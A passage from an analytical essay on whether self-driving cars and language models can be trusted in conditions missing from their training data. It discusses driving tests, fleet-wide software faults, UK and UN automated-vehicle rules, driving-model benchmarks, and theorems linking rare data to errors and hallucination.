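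Proponents of the parity argument accept that nobody can prove data complete. They challenge the premise that nobody may assume a system performs well under conditions its data do not represent. We make that assumption about every new driver, so either the premise is too strict or we have a reason to trust people that doesn't apply to machines.

Some people who compare self-driving cars to human drivers want the cars to take a test too. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued that sensors, maps and algorithms differ between manufacturers, so cars vary in how well they drive, just as people do. Henry Liu, also at Michigan, made a similar proposal in 2024. Liu thinks a basic competency test should be easy for any company confident enough to deploy on a large scale, but concedes that no test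 could prevent all crashes (Fortune, 2024). A stronger claim is that a test good enough for a 16-year-old is good enough for a car. Koopman has often heard this claim and has written rebuttals of it.

### What a driving test measures

In Great Britain, a learner has to read a number plate from 20 metres, answer multiple-choice questions about the rules of the road, and spot developing hazards in video clips. The learner then drives for about 40 minutes with an examiner and fails for a single serious mistake. Only some of these drives include an emergency stop. In California, the drive takes about 20 minutes.

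Sivak and Schoettle say that most licensing tests cover vision, knowledge of the rules and physical driving skills. Koopman's *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020) lists some of what the tests leave out, such as spinning out, a burst tyre and failed brakes. Koopman's own test included another car running a red light, but only by chance.

A road test is almost useless for measuring crash risk. A 40-minute test at 20 mph covers about 13 miles. By the rule of three, 13 miles without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the driver crashes less than about once every four miles. US drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. The examiner also observes mirror checks, following distances and hesitation, which are much more informative than the absence of a crash, but only about the situations that come up.

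Newly licensed drivers crash more than others. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. Youth is only part of the reason. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak found in 2003 that the crash rate of new drivers in Nova Scotia fell by about 40% over their first seven months, too quickly for age to explain. Many people therefore pass the test while they are still learning to drive safely.

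Graduated licences deal with part of this problem. Every US state has them, typically starting with a supervised stage, then a period of driving alone with limits on night driving and young passengers, and finally a full licence. A 2011 Cochrane review of 34 studies found that crash rates among young drivers fell under every scheme studied. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was about 15%. That figure is per head of population, so it may partly reflect 16-year-olds driving less.

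A graduated licence works much like an operational design domain (ODD) for people, because it keeps novices out of some dangerous conditions while they gain experience. Contrary to the parity argument, then, society relies on more than a short test. Robotaxi companies can similarly start with a human behind the wheel on a few streets and expand from there.

### What the examiner takes for granted

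Licensing also requires a minimum age, which few people think of as a test. A 12-year-old who drives well still can't get a licence. Koopman argues that "being 16" stands in for abilities no examiner checks, such as handling ambiguity, thinking about consequences and taking more care in unpredictable situations. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* makes the same point with a deer on the highway, a flood and cars sliding on an icy hill. Driving schools don't teach all of these cases, and people handle them with common sense.

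What we already know about people makes a short driving test informative. Suppose 95% of 17-year-olds would stop at a deeply flooded road, regardless of how well they park or steer. Then 95% of those who pass the test would stop, although no examiner tested it. That figure comes entirely from our prior knowledge of people. If a car passes the same test with the same marks, the examiner has no such figure for it and can't get one from the drive, so the car might stop at 99% of floods or at 20%.

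Our knowledge of human drivers comes from experience, because licensing authorities have seen what millions of them did after passing the test. Regulators could learn about machines in the same way. If they tracked the crash rates of 20 different automated systems that had passed the same test, they would start to learn what a pass predicts. This would take a long time because there are few companies and they update their software often.

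Koopman's substitute for age is good engineering practice. Aircraft engineers design carefully and use tests to check that the design process worked, rather than just flying the aircraft to see whether it crashes. This is sensible, but there is less evidence for engineering practice as a predictor than there is for age. Insurers have extensive crash statistics by age, while nobody has comparable statistics on how well a development process predicts a learned system's behaviour in unlisted conditions.

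A large driving record is a better substitute for the background knowledge that an examiner has about a person, because it measures harm directly and requires no assumption about judgement. Waymo's record can largely replace that knowledge on the streets where its cars have driven.

But a new company has no driving record before its first driverless mile, and it can't rely on Waymo's, because its cars may fail in different ways. By contrast, earlier drivers' records are evidence about a new human driver, because people are alike in the relevant respects. A person who learned in Phoenix may drive in Boston in January, and we expect some extra caution on the snow. Waymo's miles in Phoenix don't justify expecting the same of its cars.

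### Common sense and its limits

Koopman wrote in 2020 that people are moderately good at noticing when they don't understand a situation, while machine learning is "notoriously bad" at it. How far this is still true depends on how well newer models cope with novelty. Judgement also matters when following the rules leads to a bad result. If a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane on a two-lane road, most people will cross the double yellow line when nothing is coming, while a car that only follows the rules could wait several hours for a tow truck.

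A defender of machines can reply that people use their common sense unreliably. Many drivers in Austin, for example, illegally pass stopped school buses. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, list incidents in which robotaxis got stuck in wet concrete or dragged downed power lines along a street, but acknowledge that human drivers make all these types of mistake too.

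The comparison with human drivers is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to be perfect, but it doesn't remove the difference between the two. Koopman and Widen point out that safety engineers have often relied on a human operator to keep a machine within its limits. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has to keep itself within its limits, so matching a person's steering and braking would not be enough.

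### One fault in a thousand cars

Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has an independent 2% chance of mishandling a junction where the traffic lights are out. About 20 will fail, and the chance that more than 50 do is far below one in a million. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same software release, which has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes every car mishandle such a junction. The expected number of failures is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that no cars fail and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do.

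The same average can involve different amounts of harm, because 1,000 stalled cars can block fire engines that would get past 20. Koopman and Widen describe several mass strandings of robotaxis, one of which reportedly happened because a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. They also mention a recall of a driving automation system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Many human drivers do this too, but a software update can make a whole fleet start doing it on the same day.

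Shared software also makes a weak test more dangerous. Suppose one in 20 drivers who pass should have failed. Among a million new human drivers, about 50,000 would be unsafe, a steady number that insurers can allow for. But all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so the same error rate means a 5% chance that every car is unsafe. An error rate that is tolerable in a test for individuals may therefore be too high in a test for a fleet.

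Human errors aren't fully independent either, since fog, ice or a badly marked junction can cause many drivers to make mistakes on the same morning. Companies can limit the effect of a shared fault by giving a new release to 50 cars before the other 950. This catches faults that appear often, but 50 cars are unlikely to meet a rare condition during a short trial.

Koopman uses another thought experiment to argue against parity with new drivers as the standard for machines. In it, every car in a city drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. Each car would meet the standard that society accepts for a young person, yet the roads could become much more dangerous. Suppose novices have three times the crash rate of other drivers and do 5% of the driving. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1 times that of experienced drivers. If every car drove like a novice, the overall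 rate would rise to 3 times that of experienced drivers, about 2.7 times as high as before.

Society tolerates young drivers because they are few, they improve within a few years, and other drivers compensate for their mistakes. An automated fleet could improve faster than a teenager, but nothing guarantees that it will. Matching the least experienced licensed driver is therefore too low a standard for a large fleet, even if it would be reasonable for a single car.

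### Blame and repair

A person who drives recklessly can lose their licence or go to prison, and fear of this encourages caution. A car has no such fear, but the company behind it can lose money and permits. California's freeway ban probably gave Waymo a stronger incentive than a fine gives most motorists. But a driver facing a flooded road can think about the consequences at that moment, whereas a company's incentives affect what its engineers do months earlier. Those incentives help with floods only if the engineers thought of floods or made the car cautious in general.

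Machines have a clear advantage after a mistake because a company can send a correction to every car. When one driver learns to stop at floods by ruining an engine, other drivers learn little from it. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day and meets some odd condition once in ten million miles, or about 36 times a year. If it fails every time until the company installs a working fix 30 days after the first failure, it will fail about four times in total. Human drivers who covered the same distance and failed one time in ten would fail about 3.6 times every year. The fleet's total would be roughly equal to theirs after a year and lower from then on.

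The calculation assumes that the fix works, but Waymo's first update for school buses did not fully work. It also covers only one condition, and if the tail is heavy, others will keep appearing. Updates can also spread new faults as quickly as repairs, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

### Which human?

British lawmakers have already adopted a version of the parity argument. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than merely as safe as someone who has just passed a test. According to the Department for Transport, this is also the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely.

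How much evidence a developer needs depends on which human drivers are the benchmark. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and says that 28% of fatal crashes involve drivers impaired by alcohol. If those drivers account for few of the miles, excluding them lowers the rate to about 0.79 and raises the death-free distance needed to show parity from about 272 million miles to 378 million. The rate also differs by state, at 0.51 in Massachusetts and 1.73 in South Carolina.

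According to a student's notes on the same talk, Koopman said that automated vehicles should be 100 times better than human drivers, with a factor of ten for uncertainty and another ten for the redistribution of risk. A safety margin like this could partly make up for unknown conditions, but the two factors of ten are round numbers, not calculated ones. Demonstrating a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers would also take about 27 billion miles of driving without a death.

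### What the law asks for instead of complete data

*Automated vehicles* (2026), which the British government published for consultation in June, sets out ten draft principles. A vehicle should, for example, obey traffic laws, respond to hazards, adapt to weather, interact safely with emergency services and recognise its own limits. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

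The draft doesn't set a numerical target for crashes. The government explains that early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results, and that crash figures arrive too late for authorisation decisions. It proposes to assess behaviour instead. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard for lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

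The British government reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers. A driving examiner makes the same inference about a learner, and it has the same weakness in both cases, because good behaviour in tested situations is weaker evidence about untested ones. The draft principles are only one safeguard in a scheme that also includes technical approval, monitoring on the road and powers to investigate and penalise. Where developers compare a vehicle with human drivers or use data from them, the data should, under the draft, represent comparable places and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, but it does not have to be complete.

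The United Nations had already used a similar benchmark for a much narrower task. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between opposing directions. The original version, in force since January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. The systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

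The European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two models for deciding what is preventable in three types of motorway event. In a simplified example, the reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 17 metres before braking and 18 while braking, or 35 in total. A collision with a stationary obstacle that appears 40 metres ahead is therefore preventable, but if the obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, the collision is not preventable unless the car can steer round it. This works for distances and speeds, but no such formula determines whether a competent driver would notice that a worker is holding the stop sign.

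In conditions that the relevant clauses don't specify, the regulation also requires the system to minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, according to the text reproduced by Lexploria. The system must hand control back to the driver when it meets events such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. The driver therefore supplies much of the common sense that the system may lack, which is impossible in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

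A broader UN regulation will cover systems that do all the driving. The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for it in June 2026, along with a parallel global technical regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

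The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, explains that manufacturers must support a safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests, because no single method is enough. They must also manage safety throughout the system's life and report incidents after release. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies on these processes more than on strict pass-fail tests. It is therefore closer to Koopman's emphasis on engineering practice than to a driving test taken by the car.

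This flexibility makes the human benchmark hard to enforce. Commenting on the draft global regulation, Consumer Reports (2026) said that comparing a system with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that without independent review, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. In May 2026, Britain proposed that, under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the system with a model driver or assess its behaviour. The explanations would show each manufacturer's reasoning, but two manufacturers could still choose different hypothetical drivers.

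In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Koopman and Widen proposed judging each crash by what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done in the same situation. A computer driver would owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be liable for any breach. If a car hit a child on a sled whom a reasonable driver would have avoided, the company couldn't excuse itself by showing that its fleet had fewer crashes overall, or that its training data contained no children on sleds.

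Their rule requires reasonable behaviour in each case, whatever data the developers collected. Courts already apply such a standard to people, so nobody has to list conditions in advance. But a court can apply it only after a crash, so it is better suited to deciding who pays than to deciding whether to release a car. It also raises a difficult question about conditions that confuse both machines and people, because the manufacturer meets the standard if a reasonable driver would have crashed too, even if better sensors could have prevented the crash.

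## Does a model that generalises need complete data?

People can stop at a flood because of what they learned outside driving lessons, and a machine might also learn such things from other data. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and suggest that a machine able to generalise and reason well might not need extensive driving data either. The car might then be able to handle situations missing from its driving data.

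This reply is an objection to the premise that nobody may assume a model will perform well under conditions its data do not represent. The grid of data points already gave one exception, for situations between known ones. But a flood or an electric scooter may lie far from anything in the driving data, so the model would have to use general knowledge for much more than filling in the gaps between examples.

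### From general knowledge to steering

Developers who take this approach start with a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, images and often video to answer questions about pictures. That material almost certainly includes pictures of floods and stories about stranded cars. The developers then train the network on recordings of driving, so that it outputs a path for the car as well as words. They hope it will recognise the flood from the first round of training and stop as it learned to in the second.

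*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes training a driving model in stages. The developers began with a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers meant to teach physical common sense. Only about 24,700 of these concerned videos of driving. The developers then taught the model to predict the car's path over about the next six seconds, using a collection of 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. Next, they trained it on 700,000 video segments with written explanations that link what the driver did to a visible cause, such as a stop sign that made the driver slow down. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They rewarded explanations that another AI model graded highly, paths that matched the explanations, and safe driving.

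In the last stage, when the developers rewarded only good explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the path matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for matching raised the share to 85%. The mismatch is a difficulty for the reply, because a model can explain correctly that a lane is closed and still plan a path into it. Evidence that it understands a scene is therefore not enough to show that it will plan a suitable path.

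### Rare clips

Waymo published a dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for testing how well such models handle unusual situations. Its 4,021 driving clips include animals on the road, cyclists losing control and people in uniform directing traffic. In a case study of the selection method, the researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs and found 6,888 miles that met their criteria. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the clips from those miles, so the final selection represented about 0.03% of the driving searched.

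To score a planner, raters give each of three possible paths through a scene a mark from 0 to 10. The planner's path gets the mark of the rated path it follows, but the mark falls quickly if the path strays too far from all three. No path scores less than 4, even one that turns right where every rated path turns left. The table gives results for six planners that outside teams submitted. A diffusion planner starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a path.

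| Planner | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | vision-language model | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | diffusion planner | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | vision-language model | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | diffusion planner | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | vision-language model | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | small image network | 7.543 |

One of the three vision-language models came first, but another barely beat a small network with no language model, so general knowledge doesn't seem decisive in rare situations. Xu and colleagues report that extra driving data helped the vision-language models more than the diffusion planners, and suggest that written reasoning lets these models use what different datasets have in common. The scores give this little support, because HMVLM trained only on Waymo's clips and still beat AutoVLA, which used two more datasets.

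The test also measures performance in rare conditions, not in ones absent from the training data. The dataset's 2,037 training clips and 1,505 test clips are sorted into the same 11 categories, so a planner that steers round a sofa in a test clip may have trained on clips of other furniture. In a separate experiment, training on the rare clips raised the score of Waymo's simple planner only from 7.14 to 7.22. Perhaps the planner could already handle most of these scenes, as we would expect if the reply is right, or the score isn't very sensitive to improvements in driving.

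Waymo's engineers began even their search for unusual scenes with a list of categories. They wrote rules for most of the categories, and the rules relied on labels that existing software had attached to the logs. If that software had labelled an electric scooter's rider as an ordinary pedestrian, the rules could easily have missed the scene. The engineers also added a category of scenes found by asking Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects. This makes the selection less dependent on the rules, but somebody still has to name the objects.

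*Alpamayo-R1* reports that training a driving model with written explanations helped more on difficult clips than on ordinary ones. The model proposed six paths for each clip, and its error was the average distance between the closest of these and the path the human driver took. Training with explanations reduced this error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres on difficult clips, or by about 12%, compared with about 5% on ordinary ones. NVIDIA recorded the test clips in different areas from the training clips, so the model couldn't have succeeded by memorising particular junctions.

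However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of general knowledge, because both versions of the model had the same earlier training and only one learned to write explanations. The 12% is therefore evidence that learning to write explanations helps, and a version without the general training might have gained as much from it. Choosing the closest of six paths also overstates any model's accuracy, because a car can follow only one. In another test, the path the fully trained model rated most likely was on average 1.94 metres from the human driver's.

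A much larger successor did little better on this measure. According to NVIDIA, the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super had an error of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult clips, against 0.916 metres for a smaller predecessor. A benchmark of reasoning about driving scenes supports the reply better. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on it, higher than Alpamayo 2 Super's 0.433. General training evidently teaches a model a lot about roads, but the benchmark grades explanations and doesn't test whether GPT-5.5 can steer.

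### In the simulator and on the road

A recorded clip can't show what would have happened if the car had taken a different path, so *Alpamayo-R1* also reports tests in a simulator, where the model drove through 75 difficult 20-second scenes. It left the road in 11% of scenes with explanations and 17% without, and came too close to another road user in 3% with explanations and 4% without. The paper presents the second result as a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one event in 75 scenes, and the margins of error are two or three percentage points.

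The simulator is a limited test of how the car handles unfamiliar conditions. Other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The developers also excluded events in which the car was more than 4 metres from its recorded path, because the simulated images could be unreliable there. If the car swerved widely round a strange obstacle and then left the road, the failure might not have been counted.

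Alpamayo 2 Super later drove through 913 simulated scenes and scored 1.50, against 1.37 for its smaller predecessor. *Alpamayo-R1* defines this score as the average distance in kilometres between events such as leaving the road. The scores have margins of error of 0.13 and 0.10, so their ranges overlap and the improvement isn't certain.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the simulator measures general knowledge. Its 68-million-parameter driving model trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, yet it outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator. Those models have about 150 times as many parameters, and Alpamayo 1 had more than 40 times as much driving data. The smaller model did have about seven hours of training data from scenes made for this simulator, which may have helped. Even so, a model with no language training could hardly have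 outscored them if success depended mainly on general knowledge.

KE:SAI also explains why models can fail to generalise despite having plenty of data. In most recordings little happens, so a car's current speed is a very good predictor of its speed a moment later. A network can get most of its training examples right by keeping the car's speed constant and making little use of the camera images. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. More recordings of uneventful driving would only reinforce this shortcut. The developers avoided this by withholding the car's speed until the network had learned to interpret the images.

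There is much less evidence from real roads. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a test car handled complex city streets without human intervention, but gives neither the distance driven nor the number of unusual situations the car met. Its illustrated example is a junction with a red light. Waymo's cars have driven much further, but their crash record doesn't separate unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones.

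The model that developers test may also differ from the one that runs in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that a driving model has to respond in time using only the computing power on board. NVIDIA therefore offers Alpamayo 2 Super partly as a teacher for smaller models. A small model that imitates it well in common situations might not do so in rare ones, so developers would have to test the small model separately.

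### What a learner can't infer

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a different, theoretical reason to think that rare examples matter. It divides the world into subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. Some of them will appear exactly once in a dataset of n examples. A learner can't tell from one example whether its subpopulation is fairly rare, with a frequency of around 1/n, or so rare that it will probably never appear again. If the learner ignores the example and the subpopulation is only fairly rare, it risks getting every later member wrong, so the best policy is to memorise every example of this kind.

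Memorising has a precise meaning here. A learner has memorised an example's label if it gives the right label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. Feldman proves that, on average,

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × M,

where M is the number of examples seen once that the learner still gets wrong, and τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

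In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 examples, 50,000 subpopulations and ten equally common labels. The most common subpopulation is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A learner that merely guessed their labels would get nine-tenths of them wrong, which would add

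8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000 ≈ 0.07

to its error. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, so refusing to memorise would raise it to about 22%.

The 15% is even more relevant to the open-world argument. By the Good-Turing estimate, 17% of new examples will come from subpopulations that the dataset lacks. Guessing their labels gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten, which adds up to errors on about 15% of all new examples. Nearly all of the best possible learner's mistakes are therefore due to missing data.

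This result shows that generalisation can't make up for gaps only if a learner needs an example from a subpopulation to work out its label. Feldman concentrates on problems where that is often true. Proponents of general training deny that it's true of floods, because a model might recognise one from photographs on the web. The theorem measures how much error results from gaps that a learner can't bridge, but we can't use it to tell which gaps those are.

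Later work supports part of Feldman's account. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), describes evidence that networks tend to memorise unusual examples, and that removing the most strongly memorised ones from the training data makes networks less accurate on new data. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

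A model can sometimes handle combinations that its training data lacked. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up three handwritten digits. The digit 9 was the rarest in training, and every test example contained at least one 9, mostly in combinations missing from the training data. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results was accurate, while one that processed all three as a single picture did much worse. Another experiment included characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks that processed characters separately could still handle two of these together, provided they had memorised the training examples.

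A car that learned heavy rain and damaged signs separately might therefore cope with a damaged sign in heavy rain. This is a good answer to the worry that ordinary features multiply into too many combinations to collect, although it depends on the network's design, and real images don't come neatly divided into digits. It doesn't help with features that are entirely new. In the simple linear model that Zhou and colleagues analyse, every feature missing from the training data adds

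(probability of the feature) × (its true effect)²

to the expected error. General training can shorten the list of missing features, since the web contains far more kinds of object than any fleet's recordings, but something invented next year will be missing from both.

Liu and Feng explain why a condition may have little effect on the network even when it appears in the training data. During training, an algorithm uses each batch of examples to estimate how to adjust the network's parameters. Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical and the others contribute nothing useful on average. Under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the estimated adjustment is then at least a million times what it would be if the algorithm ignored the ordinary examples, so the useful information is lost in noise. Standard methods for giving rare examples more weight usually cope with imbalances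 of up to about a thousand to one, but imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one.

Training mainly on the critical examples would reduce the noise, but developers must first define and find them. Liu and Feng therefore treat better generalisation as one of three possible approaches, alongside making better use of rare data and preventing dangerous situations. They consider language and vision models promising, but warn that such models sometimes make things up.

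### Generating the missing scenes

Developers can also create scenes that their cars have never recorded. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates matching camera and laser-scanner data for the company's simulator. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

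A generator like this can easily produce thousands of elephant scenes from one, in any weather and at any distance. But a condition appears only if somebody requests it or something in the generator's training videos leads to it, so the question of completeness now applies to the generator. Generated scenes also don't show how often a condition occurs on real roads, so developers can't use them to estimate the missing mass.

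Waymo's examples also included a cul-de-sac under flood water with furniture floating in it. Two months later, one of its cars failed to stop at a flooded road. A company's ability to simulate a condition therefore doesn't guarantee that its cars can handle it. The incident isn't evidence that simulation failed, though, because the public record doesn't show whether Waymo had trained or tested that car's software on simulated floods.

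### Testing what the data lack

None of these benchmarks directly measures how a model performs under conditions missing from its driving data. A company could do so by finishing the training, collecting new scenes at random from real driving, and asking annotators to pick out those with conditions that the driving data lack. If the missing mass is 0.002, then 750,000 new scenes should include about 1,500 of these. Suppose the car handles all 1,500 correctly. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 0.2% of such scenes. Unfamiliar conditions would then cause a failure in at most

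0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004

of all scenes, or four in a million. Without evidence of generalisation, the company would have to assume failure in every unfamiliar scene, and the limit would be 500 times higher.

Reducing the missing mass itself to four in a million would be much harder. It would take about 2.4 billion samples in the earlier example, which had a million samples, 10,000 conditions and a fairly light tail. Generalisation could therefore be a very strong reply, because testing for it could take far less data than filling the gaps.

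A larger sample would reduce the test's weaknesses but not remove them. The sample will probably miss the rarest conditions, which may include the deadliest, and annotators still have to recognise a new condition as new. If the company retrains the model, it needs to test it again, because the model may have lost an ability, and it needs fresh scenes to do so, because any used for retraining are no longer unfamiliar.

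Because training data can never be proven complete, a company still cannot assume that its model will generalise. But it can measure how often the model does, and a random sample is enough to set an upper limit on the failure rate. Proving that the model handles every condition missing from its training data would require a test set that includes all of those conditions, and nobody can prove that a test set is complete either.

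## Does the argument apply to general-purpose language models?

The open-world argument comes from the safety engineering of machines such as cars, and some of its premises fit general-purpose language models better than others do. A driving model has one task, even though roads vary, while a general-purpose language model, such as those behind chat assistants, may write letters, check contracts, repair software and answer medical questions. Its developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. They then adjust its behaviour in post-training, for example by rewarding helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests.

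### The premises away from the road

The premise that relevant conditions have no known limit fits general-purpose language models very well. Nobody knows which features of a prompt affect safety, and users keep inventing new tasks. The number of possible prompts is weaker evidence. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 fragments, but most are gibberish and many of the rest mean the same thing. If the model can also run programs or browse the web, the relevant conditions include the state of every file and website it can reach. There is usually no operational design domain (ODD) to exclude any of this.

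Pretraining data is still finite, but it covers far more of the world than any fleet's recordings. Unlike the images in the traffic-sign dataset, though, web pages generally don't come with the right answer, so a subject can be common in the data while the correct response to it is rare. For example, a million pages about computer break-ins can cover the subject thoroughly without showing what an AI system should do when it comes across a stranger's password. Examples of the right behaviour come mainly from post-training.

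It is still a sound rule for a safety case not to assume that a model will perform well under conditions missing from its training data. But the rule is a poor prediction of how language models behave, because they routinely give sensible answers to prompts that nobody has written before. They also make mistakes that more data might not fix. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning first, reliably counts letters. If the two models had similar training data, as the paper assumes, the mistake came from a weakness in the model rather than a gap in the data.

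The rarity of dangerous inputs is less reassuring for language models than for cars, because some users search for them. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a trillion would make a model give dangerous help. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive such a prompt about once every 1,000 days if nobody looked for one. But anyone who finds one can use it repeatedly or post it online. An estimate of missing mass, the total probability of inputs not yet seen, assumes that future prompts will resemble past ones, so it doesn't account for users who deliberately choose different ones.

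A bad answer from a language model is usually less likely to cause an injury than a bad steering command, because somebody has to read it, believe it and act on it first. Dangerous projects also take materials, skill and time. If one answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, readers act on one in 100 of those, and acting does harm one time in ten, then one answer in a million leads to harm. This protection is weaker when the model acts through tools, because nobody has to read the output before it takes effect.

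### Facts that appear once

The clearest formal link between missing data and errors concerns false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, equally often in real text.

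Suppose the training data consist of a million reports of people's lunches, and 200,000 of the facts in them appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about a fifth of future reports will contain a fact that is not in the data. About a fifth of a calibrated model's statements about lunches must therefore also be absent from the data. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each true one has a huge number of false variants with a different sandwich, café or day, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

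Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where M is the number of facts seen once divided by n, the number of training documents. If there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact and the model is perfectly calibrated, the limit is

0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.193.

At least 19% of the model's statements about lunch would be false, even though the training data contained no falsehoods. If the miscalibration were 0.15, this minimum would drop to about 4%, so a model can avoid the bound by predicting text less accurately.

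The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all of these facts are true. It also assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that, given the data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Facts about somebody who eats the same lunch every day would violate the last assumption, because a model could learn the habit. The proof also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala chose most of these conditions to make the model's task easier, and they expect more hallucination in practice.

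Feldman's theorem about rare examples didn't show which gaps in the training data a learner can fill by generalising. Arbitrary facts, by definition, can't be inferred from other facts, so even a highly skilled learner can't work out what a stranger ate for lunch. For such facts, a theorem confirms the open-world argument's concern about missing data and quantifies it.

However, the theorem covers only some of the knowledge a model needs. It gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic from examples. It also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which were a notorious problem when the paper appeared. Most real publications appear in several places online, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Those hallucinations must have other causes, such as a model having too little capacity to store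 every title.

### Allowing the model to abstain

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". Their example is birthdays. For each person there are 364 wrong dates, and the bound becomes

error rate ≥ S − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where N is the number of training examples and S is the share of them that contain the only answer to a particular question. If S is 0.2 and N is 100 million, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the bound is much weaker, at about 8%.

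They stress that such errors are inevitable only for models without post-training. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

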